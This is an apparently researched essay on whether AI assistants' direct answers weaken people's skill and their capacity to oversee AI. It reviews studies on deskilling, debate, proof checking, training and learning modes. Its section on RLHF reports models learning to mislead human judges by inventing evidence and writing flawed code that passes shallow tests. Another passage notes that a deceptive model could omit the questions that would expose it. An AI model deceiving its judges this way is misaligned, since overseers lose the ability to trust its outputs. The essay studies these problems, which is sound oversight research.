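Some results are more encouraging. Trattner cites an experiment by Buçinca and others in which people chose exercises with an AI's help. They later did better alone if the AI had contrasted its choice with an alternative than if it had only justified its choice. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a later project by Bastani and Chung in which two groups of students had the same AI tutor, and one also got practice problems in a personalized order. That group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher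 on the final exam. Both results compare one form of AI help with another, so they don't show that either form is better than practice without AI.

The results conflict most over whether AI help harms later performance at all. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had used AI scored higher on a later test without it, the opposite of what Shen and Tamkin found. But the first experiment tested students' knowledge of a subject, while the second tested programmers' ability to understand and debug code. People also had different reasons to use the assistant, since the students were learning about a subject for an essay and the programmers were told to finish as fast as they could. An assistant may do more harm when people just want to get a task done, as they do with much of their work.

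Trattner has proposed an experiment that could separate these possibilities. One group would see an assistant's verdict first. A second would see the evidence and record a judgment before seeing the same verdict. A third would practice without AI, and a fourth would do something unrelated. The researchers would randomly assign everyone at the same time and later test them on new claims under the same conditions. Althea's guided group resembled the second group, except that its members could see a fact-checker's rating before making their own judgment.

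## What human oversight needs from people who use AI answers

If people who rely on AI answers get less practice at judging claims, the effects could go beyond their own decisions. AI systems make mistakes and sometimes misbehave, and somebody has to notice. Oversight capacity is people's ability to notice, judge and correct these problems. The argument that direct answers weaken it has four steps:

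1. People who get direct answers have less practice at judging the subject themselves.
2. With less practice, they become worse at spotting errors.
3. Overseeing AI systems depends on people who can spot errors.
4. So if most people get direct answers, oversight becomes weaker.

Some evidence supports the first three steps. The conclusion follows only if all three hold for the same people, and no study described here tests that.

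People open fewer sources when they get an answer, which suggests that they practice judging information less on each question. But because answers are quick, someone may ask about ten subjects they would never have looked into otherwise. They would then have ten more answers to judge, so their total practice could rise.

The evidence that less practice weakens skill is also mixed. Programmers who had used AI did worst on questions about finding errors, but people who had checked claims with Althea later judged new claims about as well as people who had only read the news. In both cases, people may have missed a chance to learn, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

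### Three kinds of oversight

How much oversight depends on skill varies with who is doing it.

| Kind of oversight | Example | What people need |
|---|---|---|
| A user checks one reply | A tenant compares a deadline with the state's website | A reason to doubt the reply, and a source they can read |
| A professional supervises AI work | A doctor reviews what an AI marked on a scan | Knowledge of the field, time, and authority to overrule the AI |
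| A society contests what AI systems say | Researchers and journalists dispute what assistants tell people about a new law | Some people with independent knowledge, and a public that can follow the dispute |

The tenant can catch the error without knowing much law, but the doctor can't do the job without medical skill, so the argument applies most directly to professionals. A society needs only some people to know any one subject well, but it needs such people in every subject where AI systems might mislead people.

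### Whether professionals lose skill

Some of the most direct evidence on professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark possible growths in the video. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centers that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centers adopted it with those done without AI in the three months after.

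*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. The true drop was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. But the study had no comparison group, so differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some of the drop. The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that the drop was larger in centers that had started with higher rates. This could partly be chance, since a center with an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three.

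*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
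|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Most of the inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement, to 36.3%, disappears after accounting for which doctor did each examination. The three who had found growths least often at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Six of the 13 doctors found growths less often than at the start, five more often, and two about as often. The results are consistent with a modest decline among experienced doctors, but probably not with one as steep as the Polish estimate.

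Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during the months when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss might therefore fade once people work alone again. That would be reassuring for a doctor who gives up the software, but less so for oversight, because people who supervise an AI system usually keep using it, as the Polish doctors did.

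AI might even help people acquire a skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who trained with AI went on to score better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally. They studied only six doctors, so a few talented trainees could account for the result. All of this research is about software that points to a spot on a screen, which is quite different from an assistant that explains a subject.

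### Models that learn to convince people

Even a skilled judge could struggle to catch the errors of an AI that has learned to sound right. Companies often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training favors outputs the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training can favor wrong answers that people are likely to approve.

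*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The researchers trained the story model in two ways, once with a reward model for general preferences and once with a reward model for this task.

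| Before and after RLHF | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that people approved | Up 9.4 points | Up 6.0 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Human judgments that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | Up 18.3 points |

The outputs became barely more correct. The story model had learned to invent evidence for its answers, and the programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

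The later ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes serious problems that Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll found in the training code. The code cut the stories off so early that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it gave the reward model no story at all. The story model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When the three critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

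The critics reran only the version with the general reward and didn't repeat the part with human judges. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the programming result. The paper also includes the original researchers' reply that developers often cut off long inputs and that real people don't have time to check long articles either.

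The 2024 experiment still shows that people can become worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Its reward model never saw the story, so it could reward answers only for sounding convincing. People who rate answers without opening the sources have the same limitation.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies got the top satisfaction rating, but in a test about selling products, the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements. So satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, though these results don't show how many people were misled.

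### Debate and other help for judges

Researchers have looked for ways to help people judge an AI that knows more than they do. In one method, called debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that defending a false claim is harder for a model than exposing one.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

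| Correct judgments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies and the single adviser didn't. But the researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, which is far more often than a good assistant is wrong. In the COVID-19 study, when the adviser wrongly contradicted a judge who had been right, the judge ended up right only 49% of the time. These results show that debate protects people better than an adviser who is as likely to be wrong as right, but not that it is better than an ordinary answer from a reliable assistant.

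The judges in the science and technology debates also began below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. Many were still wrong at the end. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident voters, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Showing people evidence can also help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts in AI outputs. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. Similarly, Irons and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers when they read an AI's explanation than when they read the source.

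### Guided checking that didn't help

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the idea that an assistant should give people good questions to investigate. In their study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They knew that most of the answers were right (75% were).

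Half of the freelancers also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, the list included looking up the exact meaning of two Lojban verbs. Freelancers with a list got 73% of the answers right, and those without one got 74%. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have got them 75%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

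Experts had confirmed that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one question on each list was likely to lead people toward the right answer. But often fewer than half of the questions were likely to help, and a person who didn't know the subject couldn't easily tell which ones mattered. People had also seen GPT-4's answer before they began, so they may have looked for reasons to agree with it.

In another experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5. They got 55% right alone and 71% after the conversation, while the model by itself got 75%. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no clear difference overall, but these people did better on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the cases that matter most for oversight. The result fits the research on debate.

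### Whether a few specialists would be enough

Most passengers can't inspect an aircraft engine and don't need to, because trained people do it for them. AI could work the same way, with specialists testing the systems and everyone else taking the answers they want. Hardwig argued that it can be rational to rely on people who know more.

Because specialists can check AI systems, not every user needs to become a skilled fact-checker. But specialists miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Specialists who test a model before its release also won't see the replies it later gives users, such as one that tells a tenant the wrong deadline.

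Specialists start as learners, and the Turkish students who could get answers from a chat learned less mathematics than those who had only their books. If medical or engineering students used AI the same way, there might be fewer good specialists later. Universities can help prevent this by requiring students to practice without AI. The public needs knowledge too, because when specialists disagree about whether an AI system is safe or fair, other people have to decide whom to believe. That knowledge is harder to protect because voters don't have to take exams.

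### What a proof checker settles

People can also use tools to check an AI's work without understanding it. A proof checker, for example, is a program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. If it accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, no matter who wrote the proof or how persuasive they were.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI for a program that sorts patients by urgency, along with a proof that it works. The hospital defines "works" to mean that, for every list of patients, the output is in order of urgency. The AI supplies both, and a proof checker accepts the proof. When the hospital runs the program, the program returns an empty list every time. The proof is still correct, because an empty list has nothing out of order, but the program is useless. The hospital forgot to require that the output contain the same patients as the input.

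Once the hospital adds that requirement, the checker can show that the program sorts every possible list correctly, which ordinary testing can't do. People who know how an emergency room works still have to decide whether the two requirements describe what they want. If the program measures urgency by waiting time, for instance, it could put a sprained ankle ahead of a heart attack, and the proof would still be correct.

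Even so, this person has to understand only two short requirements, while the program might have a thousand lines. Mathematicians can likewise accept a checked proof without following every step, as long as they make sure the formal statement means what they think it does. Proof checkers therefore greatly reduce how much people have to understand, at least where someone can state the goal precisely. Nobody can do that for most of what people ask an assistant, such as whether a rash is serious.

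For those questions, a weaker AI could act as the judge instead of a person. Carro and colleagues tried this with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research by Engels and others on four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best, but in all four, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised AI became stronger.

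### Whether AI help matters more than unaided skill

Perhaps unaided skill doesn't matter, because nobody will have to check AI systems without AI. A person with a good assistant may catch more errors than an expert working alone, and if so, it would be odd to judge people by how well they do without AI. Jain and colleagues found that combining human and AI ratings, based on the AI's confidence, worked better than using either alone.

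Oversight should use AI, as the objection says, but the people involved still have to contribute something. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do best when the people were better than the AI to begin with.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment by Bowman and others in which people using an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They concluded that the people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked. A person could do well by answering when they knew the subject and deferring to the model when they didn't. The reanalysis is some of the best evidence that oversight depends on what people know. It also suggests that people will contribute less as models learn more.

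People don't have to know more than an AI to be useful, as long as they make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) explains that a person and an AI together can do better than either alone when their errors differ and there is some way to use the difference. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and a reviewer misses 30% of them, so 30 get through. If the reviewer learned the subject from the same AI and already believes 50 of those errors, all 50 will get through, along with 30% of the other 50, for a total of 65.

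Direct answers could weaken oversight even if they taught people a great deal, because a reviewer who learns from an AI might also come to share more of its mistakes. Reading other sources would help prevent this, as would learning from a different AI that doesn't make the same mistakes.

### How a guide influences an investigation

An assistant that guides people's investigations still influences their conclusions, because it chooses the sources, the questions and the next step. Someone who reads "you should vote against the new stadium" knows that the assistant has taken a side and can disagree. If the assistant instead suggests looking into the cost, the traffic and the noise, the person may reach the same conclusion, believe it is entirely their own, and never think to ask how many jobs the stadium would bring.

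*Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild form of this. Fifteen people thought aloud while using a GPT-4o-based assistant to look into two imaginary health problems each. Eight relied on the assistant's suggested follow-ups to keep the conversation going, and some ended up on topics they hadn't planned to explore. One had meant to ask more about treatment, but "it asked me about my lifestyle, and I just followed that instead". This happened both to people who used AI regularly and to people who had never used it.

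Drifting isn't always bad. A doctor might also ask about lifestyle before discussing treatment, and participants found some of the suggestions helpful. The study shows how easily a suggestion can replace a person's own question, even when nobody intends it to. But it was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people learned less than they would have by asking their own questions.

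This influence matters more when the subject is the AI itself. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with research questions, the model that wrote the answer also wrote the questions for checking it. A model that hasn't detected its own mistake is unlikely to suggest the question that would expose it, and a deceptive model could deliberately omit that question. People who use an assistant to investigate the company that built it face a similar problem. They could also ask a competitor's assistant, or write their own questions before seeing any suggestions.

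Ramesh and colleagues recommend that assistants ask people to choose their goals at the start, keep those goals on the screen, and check in when the conversation moves away from them. This would have helped the person who wanted to know about treatment. But people would choose from a list of common topics, so whoever wrote the list would still influence what people ask.

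## How AI assistants are trained and instructed to respond

The company that builds an assistant largely determines whether it tends to answer directly or ask questions, by training the model, writing its instructions and deciding what options users see. Users can ask for a different kind of help, but they don't always get it.

### Why a complete answer wins the comparison

Suppose someone asks, "Who won the World Cup in 2019?" That year the United States won the women's football World Cup, England won the men's cricket World Cup and South Africa won the men's rugby World Cup. An assistant could reply "The United States" or "Which sport do you mean?"

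In training from human preferences, raters usually read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. Suppose one reply assumes the user means football and another asks what the user means. A rater who has football in mind will see a finished, correct answer and a question that hasn't helped yet. The question becomes useful only after the user replies and the assistant answers again, which the rater never sees. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this was why models tended to assume one meaning of an ambiguous request and answer it.

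Guided investigation is at an even greater disadvantage in such a comparison because its main benefit may come a week later, when the person faces a similar problem alone. A rating of a single reply can't measure that benefit.

### Scoring the answer that follows the question

Zhang and colleagues tried scoring replies by what happened later in the conversation. They used real Google searches for which several people had found answers, so an ambiguous search often had more than one correct answer. For each search, their method has five steps:

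1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A second model plays several users, each of whom expects a different one of the correct answers, and replies to each clarifying question as that user would.
3. An answering model reads each user's reply and gives that user a final answer.
4. Each clarifying question gets a score equal to the share of users who received the answer they expected. The direct answer gets a score in the same way, except that every user receives the same answer.
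5. Training makes the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely.

In the World Cup example, there would be three users, one for each sport. "The United States" satisfies one of them and scores 1/3. "Which sport do you mean?" scores 3/3 if the model knows all three winners. If it knows only the football result, the question also scores 1/3, and the direct answer wins because the researchers broke ties in favor of direct answers. A question therefore scores higher only if the users' replies let the model answer more of them correctly.

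This scoring counts every meaning equally, so it would reward asking everyone who asks about the World Cup which sport they mean, even if 95% of them mean football and the question would waste a lot of time.

The researchers tested three small models on 1,960 searches. The scores below, out of 100, combine how many of the expected answers a system found with how many of its answers were right.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
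|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, without preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Models trained on later answers scored 4 to 6 points higher than models trained on single replies. Training on ratings of single replies improved one model slightly and barely changed the other two, so those ratings were a poor guide to which questions were useful.

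The gain from asking is probably smaller with real users. The simulated users had access to the answer they were supposed to want, and their replies could still hint at it even though the researchers discarded any that contained it. Scores also rose on searches with only one correct answer, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help even when a request is clear, but hints from the simulated users could also explain it.

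Deciding when to ask was harder than learning what to ask. The Llama 2 model that could either ask or answer answered 44% of searches directly. Its choices matched human judgments of which searches were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected from random choices. The experiment also didn't include a reply that lists the winner for each sport, which would have spared the user a question.

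The method rewards an assistant when users get the answer they expected, so it trains the assistant to give better direct answers. To train an assistant to guide users well, a developer would have to reward something else, such as how well users later solve a new problem without its help. Simulated users are less suitable for this, because a language model simulating a student may already be able to solve the problem.

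A model that reasons better isn't necessarily better at guiding people. *ProactiveEval* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) scored 22 models on planning where a conversation should go and on leading a simulated user there step by step. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 for planning (7.60 against 6.54 out of 10), but slightly lower for leading the user (8.60 against 8.78). Some of these tasks involved persuading people, which is different from helping them reach their own conclusions.

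### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it reorganized the guidance around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes support for human agency as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". OpenAI also added default behaviors for supporting agency and dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

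These two values can conflict, as when a student pastes in a homework problem and writes "just the answer." What the student wants is clear, but the answer won't help them learn to solve the next problem. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. He considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

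A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to work out what someone wants, which could help an assistant tell a student from an executive. In August, OpenAI also clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Shah and Bender had asked for something similar after Google named the "ugliest" language in India.

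Anthropic has written a constitution for its model Claude, which it describes as the final authority on its vision for Claude and says "plays a crucial role in our training process". *Claude's Constitution* (2026) accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in how to write it, unless they have said they want to improve their own skills. Anthropic also accepts that people may trust an AI as they would a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the AI is reliable and their trust depends on that reliability.

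This is close to Hardwig's view of when to defer to experts. It would settle many of the librarians' disputes if the assistant knew what each person would endorse, but the assistant often has no way to tell.

Neither company claims that its models fully follow its document. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI said in October that its models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it.

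### Learning modes

The three largest assistants each offer a mode for people who want to learn. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and later made a version available to everyone. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT that July, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini a week later. The user chooses the mode from a menu. The assistant then breaks the problem into steps and offers questions and hints, withholding the full solution while the user works on it.

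These modes are easy to leave. A user can switch study mode off in the middle of a conversation, or open a new chat and ask for the answer there. When OpenAI launched study mode, parents and schools could not lock it on. A school that builds its own tutor on OpenAI's models has more control, because the Model Spec lets developers set limits that their users must stay within.

Learning modes resemble the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish mathematics experiment, which neither lowered nor raised exam grades. But that tutor had material from teachers that a general learning mode lacks, and its students couldn't switch to the other version during a session. A mode that students can turn off at the first hard step may therefore have worse results than the tutor did.

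Students can also use a guiding assistant in different ways. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a study by Lai and others of students who talked to a Socratic chatbot, which teaches by asking questions. Higher-scoring students spent more of the conversation reflecting and evaluating, while lower-scoring students concentrated on looking for answers. The higher-scoring students may already have had better habits. If so, a learning mode will attract and help the people who need it least, much as Gross feared library instruction would.

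### How assistants respond to people who want to learn

A user can also ask for guidance in an ordinary chat. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviors that may support people's control over their own lives, using 500 simulated requests per behavior. In the "Encourage Learning" tests, the user wants guidance on a subject without being told the answer. For example, one student notices that a measure of a statistical model's fit keeps falling as they add variables, and asks the assistant to walk them through why "without directly explaining it".

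Another model, OpenAI's o3, grades each reply. The reply starts with 10 points and loses 7 for stating the answer, 5 for giving a method the student could follow without thinking, and 4 for not asking guiding questions. On the statistics question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all 10 points by suggesting that the student add some random variables and see what happened, while Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and got 0.

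The average score for encouraging learning was 33.5%. Claude 4.1 Opus did best with 62.0%, and the best OpenAI model, GPT-5, got 42.9%. A typical reply gave a detailed explanation or a step-by-step procedure and then stated the answer, even though the user had explicitly asked the assistant not to do this. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models so thoroughly to answer questions that they state the answer anyway.

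Models have changed more in how often they ask clarifying questions. The average score was only 24.2%, and 12 older models scored below 10%, but four of the newest (two versions of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus) scored between 62% and 81%. Developers can evidently train models out of answering at once. But the tendency to ask can be fragile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked questions often, but its score fell when the researchers added almost anything to the request, even a limit on the length of the reply.

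The benchmark covers only the first reply in a conversation, and all its requests are artificial. The newest models it tested date from summer 2025, so current ones may do better. AI graders agreed less with each other when scoring how well models encouraged learning than when scoring the other behaviors, though they ranked the models in nearly the same order.

A study of real conversations seems to give a much more positive picture. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that Claude taught the user in 67% of 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic used an AI system to label each conversation and gave the researchers, who work at Stanford University, only the totals.

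That figure covers only the 175,000 conversations in which people were trying to learn something. Claude taught in 117,544 of these, which is 47% of all the conversations. Plain explanations also counted as teaching. Claude mixed several methods in 61.1% of the teaching conversations, mainly demonstrated a procedure in 17.4%, and mainly explained in 12.8%. It relied mainly on examples, analogies or guiding questions in less than 9%.

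The two results fit together once we look at what each study counted.

| | Benchmark | Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Simulated users who wanted guidance without the answer | Real people who were trying to learn something |
| What counted | Helping the user work it out | Any kind of teaching, including explanation |
| Result | Average score of 33.5% | Teaching in 67% of conversations |

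If a student asks why salted cucumber releases water and an assistant clearly explains osmosis in three paragraphs, the reply counts as teaching in the analysis of Claude conversations. If the student had asked to work it out alone, the same reply would lose most of its points in the benchmark. Assistants apparently explain a great deal but seldom leave the last step to the user.

Most people who want to learn may be happy with that, and it may not hurt them. Students in several of the learning experiments did well with an assistant that explained things. A low benchmark score means a model ignored a request for guidance, and neither study tested what anyone learned.

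Users also differ in what they do with a reply. Among the 19 countries with the most conversations, Shao and colleagues found that Claude taught at similar rates regardless of how high a country's government ranked for AI readiness. But in higher-ranked countries, people more often asked for explanations (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used the output unchanged (−0.46). With only 19 countries, differences in who uses Claude and for what could easily produce this pattern.

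In the same data, about half of the conversations (49.7%) contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong output. In 42% of those, or about one in five of all conversations, the user had left something out and Claude had then misinterpreted the request. A clarifying question might have prevented some of these misunderstandings, but long rounds of clarification also counted as friction, so asking more questions wouldn't remove all of it.

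The labels behind these figures are only roughly accurate. The researchers checked the AI's labels against their own on just ten conversations per category. The two initially agreed 56% of the time, and the researchers then rewrote the instructions until the AI's labels matched theirs on all ten. An AI can pass that test and still mislabel many other conversations.

### Speed and engagement

Companies have commercial reasons to favor direct answers. People like quick answers, and someone who has to respond to three questions first may try a competitor. Each extra turn also uses computing power, which the company pays for even if the user is on a free plan or a flat subscription.

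But companies also benefit when people keep talking. They report how many people use their assistants each week or month, and someone who spends half an hour working through a problem may be more likely to come back than someone who gets an answer and leaves. This gives companies a reason to offer guided investigation, but also to end every reply with another suggestion, whether or not it helps. Message counts don't distinguish between the two. Satisfaction ratings are also unreliable, since people who had answered clarifying questions were more satisfied but also accepted more wrong replies. Sturgeon and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called social media's algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs". Those feeds keep people scrolling for longer than they intended.

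A university that pays for an AI assistant has reason to care whether students can pass an exam without it, and an employer may want staff who can catch its mistakes. Speed and time spent in conversation don't measure these abilities, so these customers would have to ask for evidence of how people perform alone.

Support for users' independence can also drop sharply from one version of a model to the next. Another part of the benchmark tested whether models turn down requests to become someone's close companion or personal adviser. Versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90%, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that companies may have incentives to stop building models that refuse. They have no direct evidence of why the scores fell, but the earlier scores show that it was possible to build models that usually refuse.

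## Choosing between an answer and an investigation

However a company trains its assistant, the assistant still has to judge whether an answer or an investigation would better serve the person making each request. The calculation below illustrates what that depends on, using a simplified model and made-up numbers.

### A rule for a single request

Suppose a person can either act on a direct answer or spend time investigating the question, with or without an assistant's guidance. Investigation is worth it if:

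*(r_A − r_I) × L + F > w × t*

r_A is the chance that the person acts on an error after getting an answer, and r_I is the chance that they do so after investigating. L is the loss from acting on an error. F is the future value of what the person learns by investigating, beyond what the answer would teach them. The investigation takes t extra hours, each worth w to the person. Like the rule for deciding whether to ask a clarifying question, this rule weighs an expected benefit against someone's time.

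Suppose 1,000 people ask similar questions and 10% of the answers are wrong, so 100 people get a wrong one. If 25% of them check it and 60% of those checks succeed, 15 people find the error and 85 act on it, which makes r_A 0.085. Suppose also that if all 1,000 investigated instead, only 50 would act on an error (r_I = 0.05), and they would learn nothing useful for later (F = 0). If an investigation takes 1.5 hours and an hour is worth $30, it costs each person $45. The group would spend $45,000 worth of time to avoid 35 errors, or about $1,286 per error. Investigation is therefore worthwhile only if an error would cost more than that, which is not the case for most everyday questions.

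Changing one number can move this threshold a long way or remove it.

| What changes | r_A | r_I | Loss above which investigation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.085 | 0.05 | $1,286 |
| Investigating takes half an hour | 0.085 | 0.05 | $429 |
| The person never checks answers | 0.10 | 0.05 | $900 |
| The person always checks answers | 0.04 | 0.05 | Never pays |
| Only 5% of answers are wrong | 0.0425 | 0.05 | Never pays |
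| The person searches badly | 0.085 | 0.12 | Never pays |

Someone who always checks the AI's answer, and catches the same 60% of errors, makes fewer errors than someone who investigates from scratch. Checking one answer is also usually quicker. If a check takes ten minutes, worth $5, it is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than about $83. So if accuracy is all that matters, investigation is the better choice only when it is more accurate than a checked answer. It would be if people's checks caught fewer than half of the errors.

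More accurate models also weaken the case for investigation. At the original checking rates, an investigation that leaves a 5% chance of error can't improve on answers that are wrong less than about 6% of the time. But people can use better models to investigate, so r_I may also fall.

If a person searches badly enough that r_I is higher than r_A, accuracy alone never justifies investigating, and higher stakes increase the expected loss. With r_I at 0.12 and $1,000 at stake, the person gives up $45 worth of time and can expect to lose another $35 through extra errors. This is a realistic possibility, since searching made people in Aslett and colleagues' experiments more likely to believe false news.

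In such cases, only F can justify investigating, and its size depends on what the person learns. Churina and colleagues distinguish learning the truth about one claim from learning how to verify claims in general, which they call metalearning. Learning the truth about one claim has little future benefit for someone who will never encounter that claim again.

An assistant that used this rule would have to guess most of the numbers. It usually doesn't know how much an error would harm the person or how well they search, and the person may not know either. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $100,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $1,000, but people buy insurance because they prefer a small certain loss to the risk of a large one.

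### Seven kinds of request

The rule is more useful for comparing requests than for calculating a threshold for each one.

| Request | What matters most | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | L and F are usually tiny | A direct answer |
| Emergency | Delay adds to the loss | One instruction and a number to call |
| Contested political question | People disagree about what an error would be | Direct answers on the facts, and the main positions on the rest |
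| Major purchase | L is high and depends on the buyer's preferences | A short comparison, then the buyer's own investigation |
| Medical decision | L is very high, but r_I may be too | Questions, an answer and a professional's check |
| Student's assignment | F is often the purpose | Help with the student's own attempt |
| Task that recurs weekly | F grows with each repetition | An answer now, and an offer to teach or automate |

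A simple factual question can have high stakes. A filing deadline is a single date, but missing it can end a lawsuit. The AI should still answer directly and link to the court's page, because the user can check one date in a minute.

In an emergency, an hour's delay can do much more than $30 worth of harm. If a child has swallowed drain cleaner, ten minutes of reading might lower the chance of a mistake by 3.5 percentage points but raise the chance of serious injury by more than that. It is better to investigate beforehand, for instance by taking a first-aid course.

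On a contested political question, people may not agree on the values of r_A and r_I. "Should our city adopt rent control?" involves factual questions, such as what happened to rents and construction in cities that tried it. An assistant can answer those directly and say how strong the evidence is. But the decision also depends on how to weigh the interests of current tenants against those of people who want to move in, and nobody can look that up. If the assistant separates the factual questions from this value judgment, voters can see more clearly what they have to decide for themselves.

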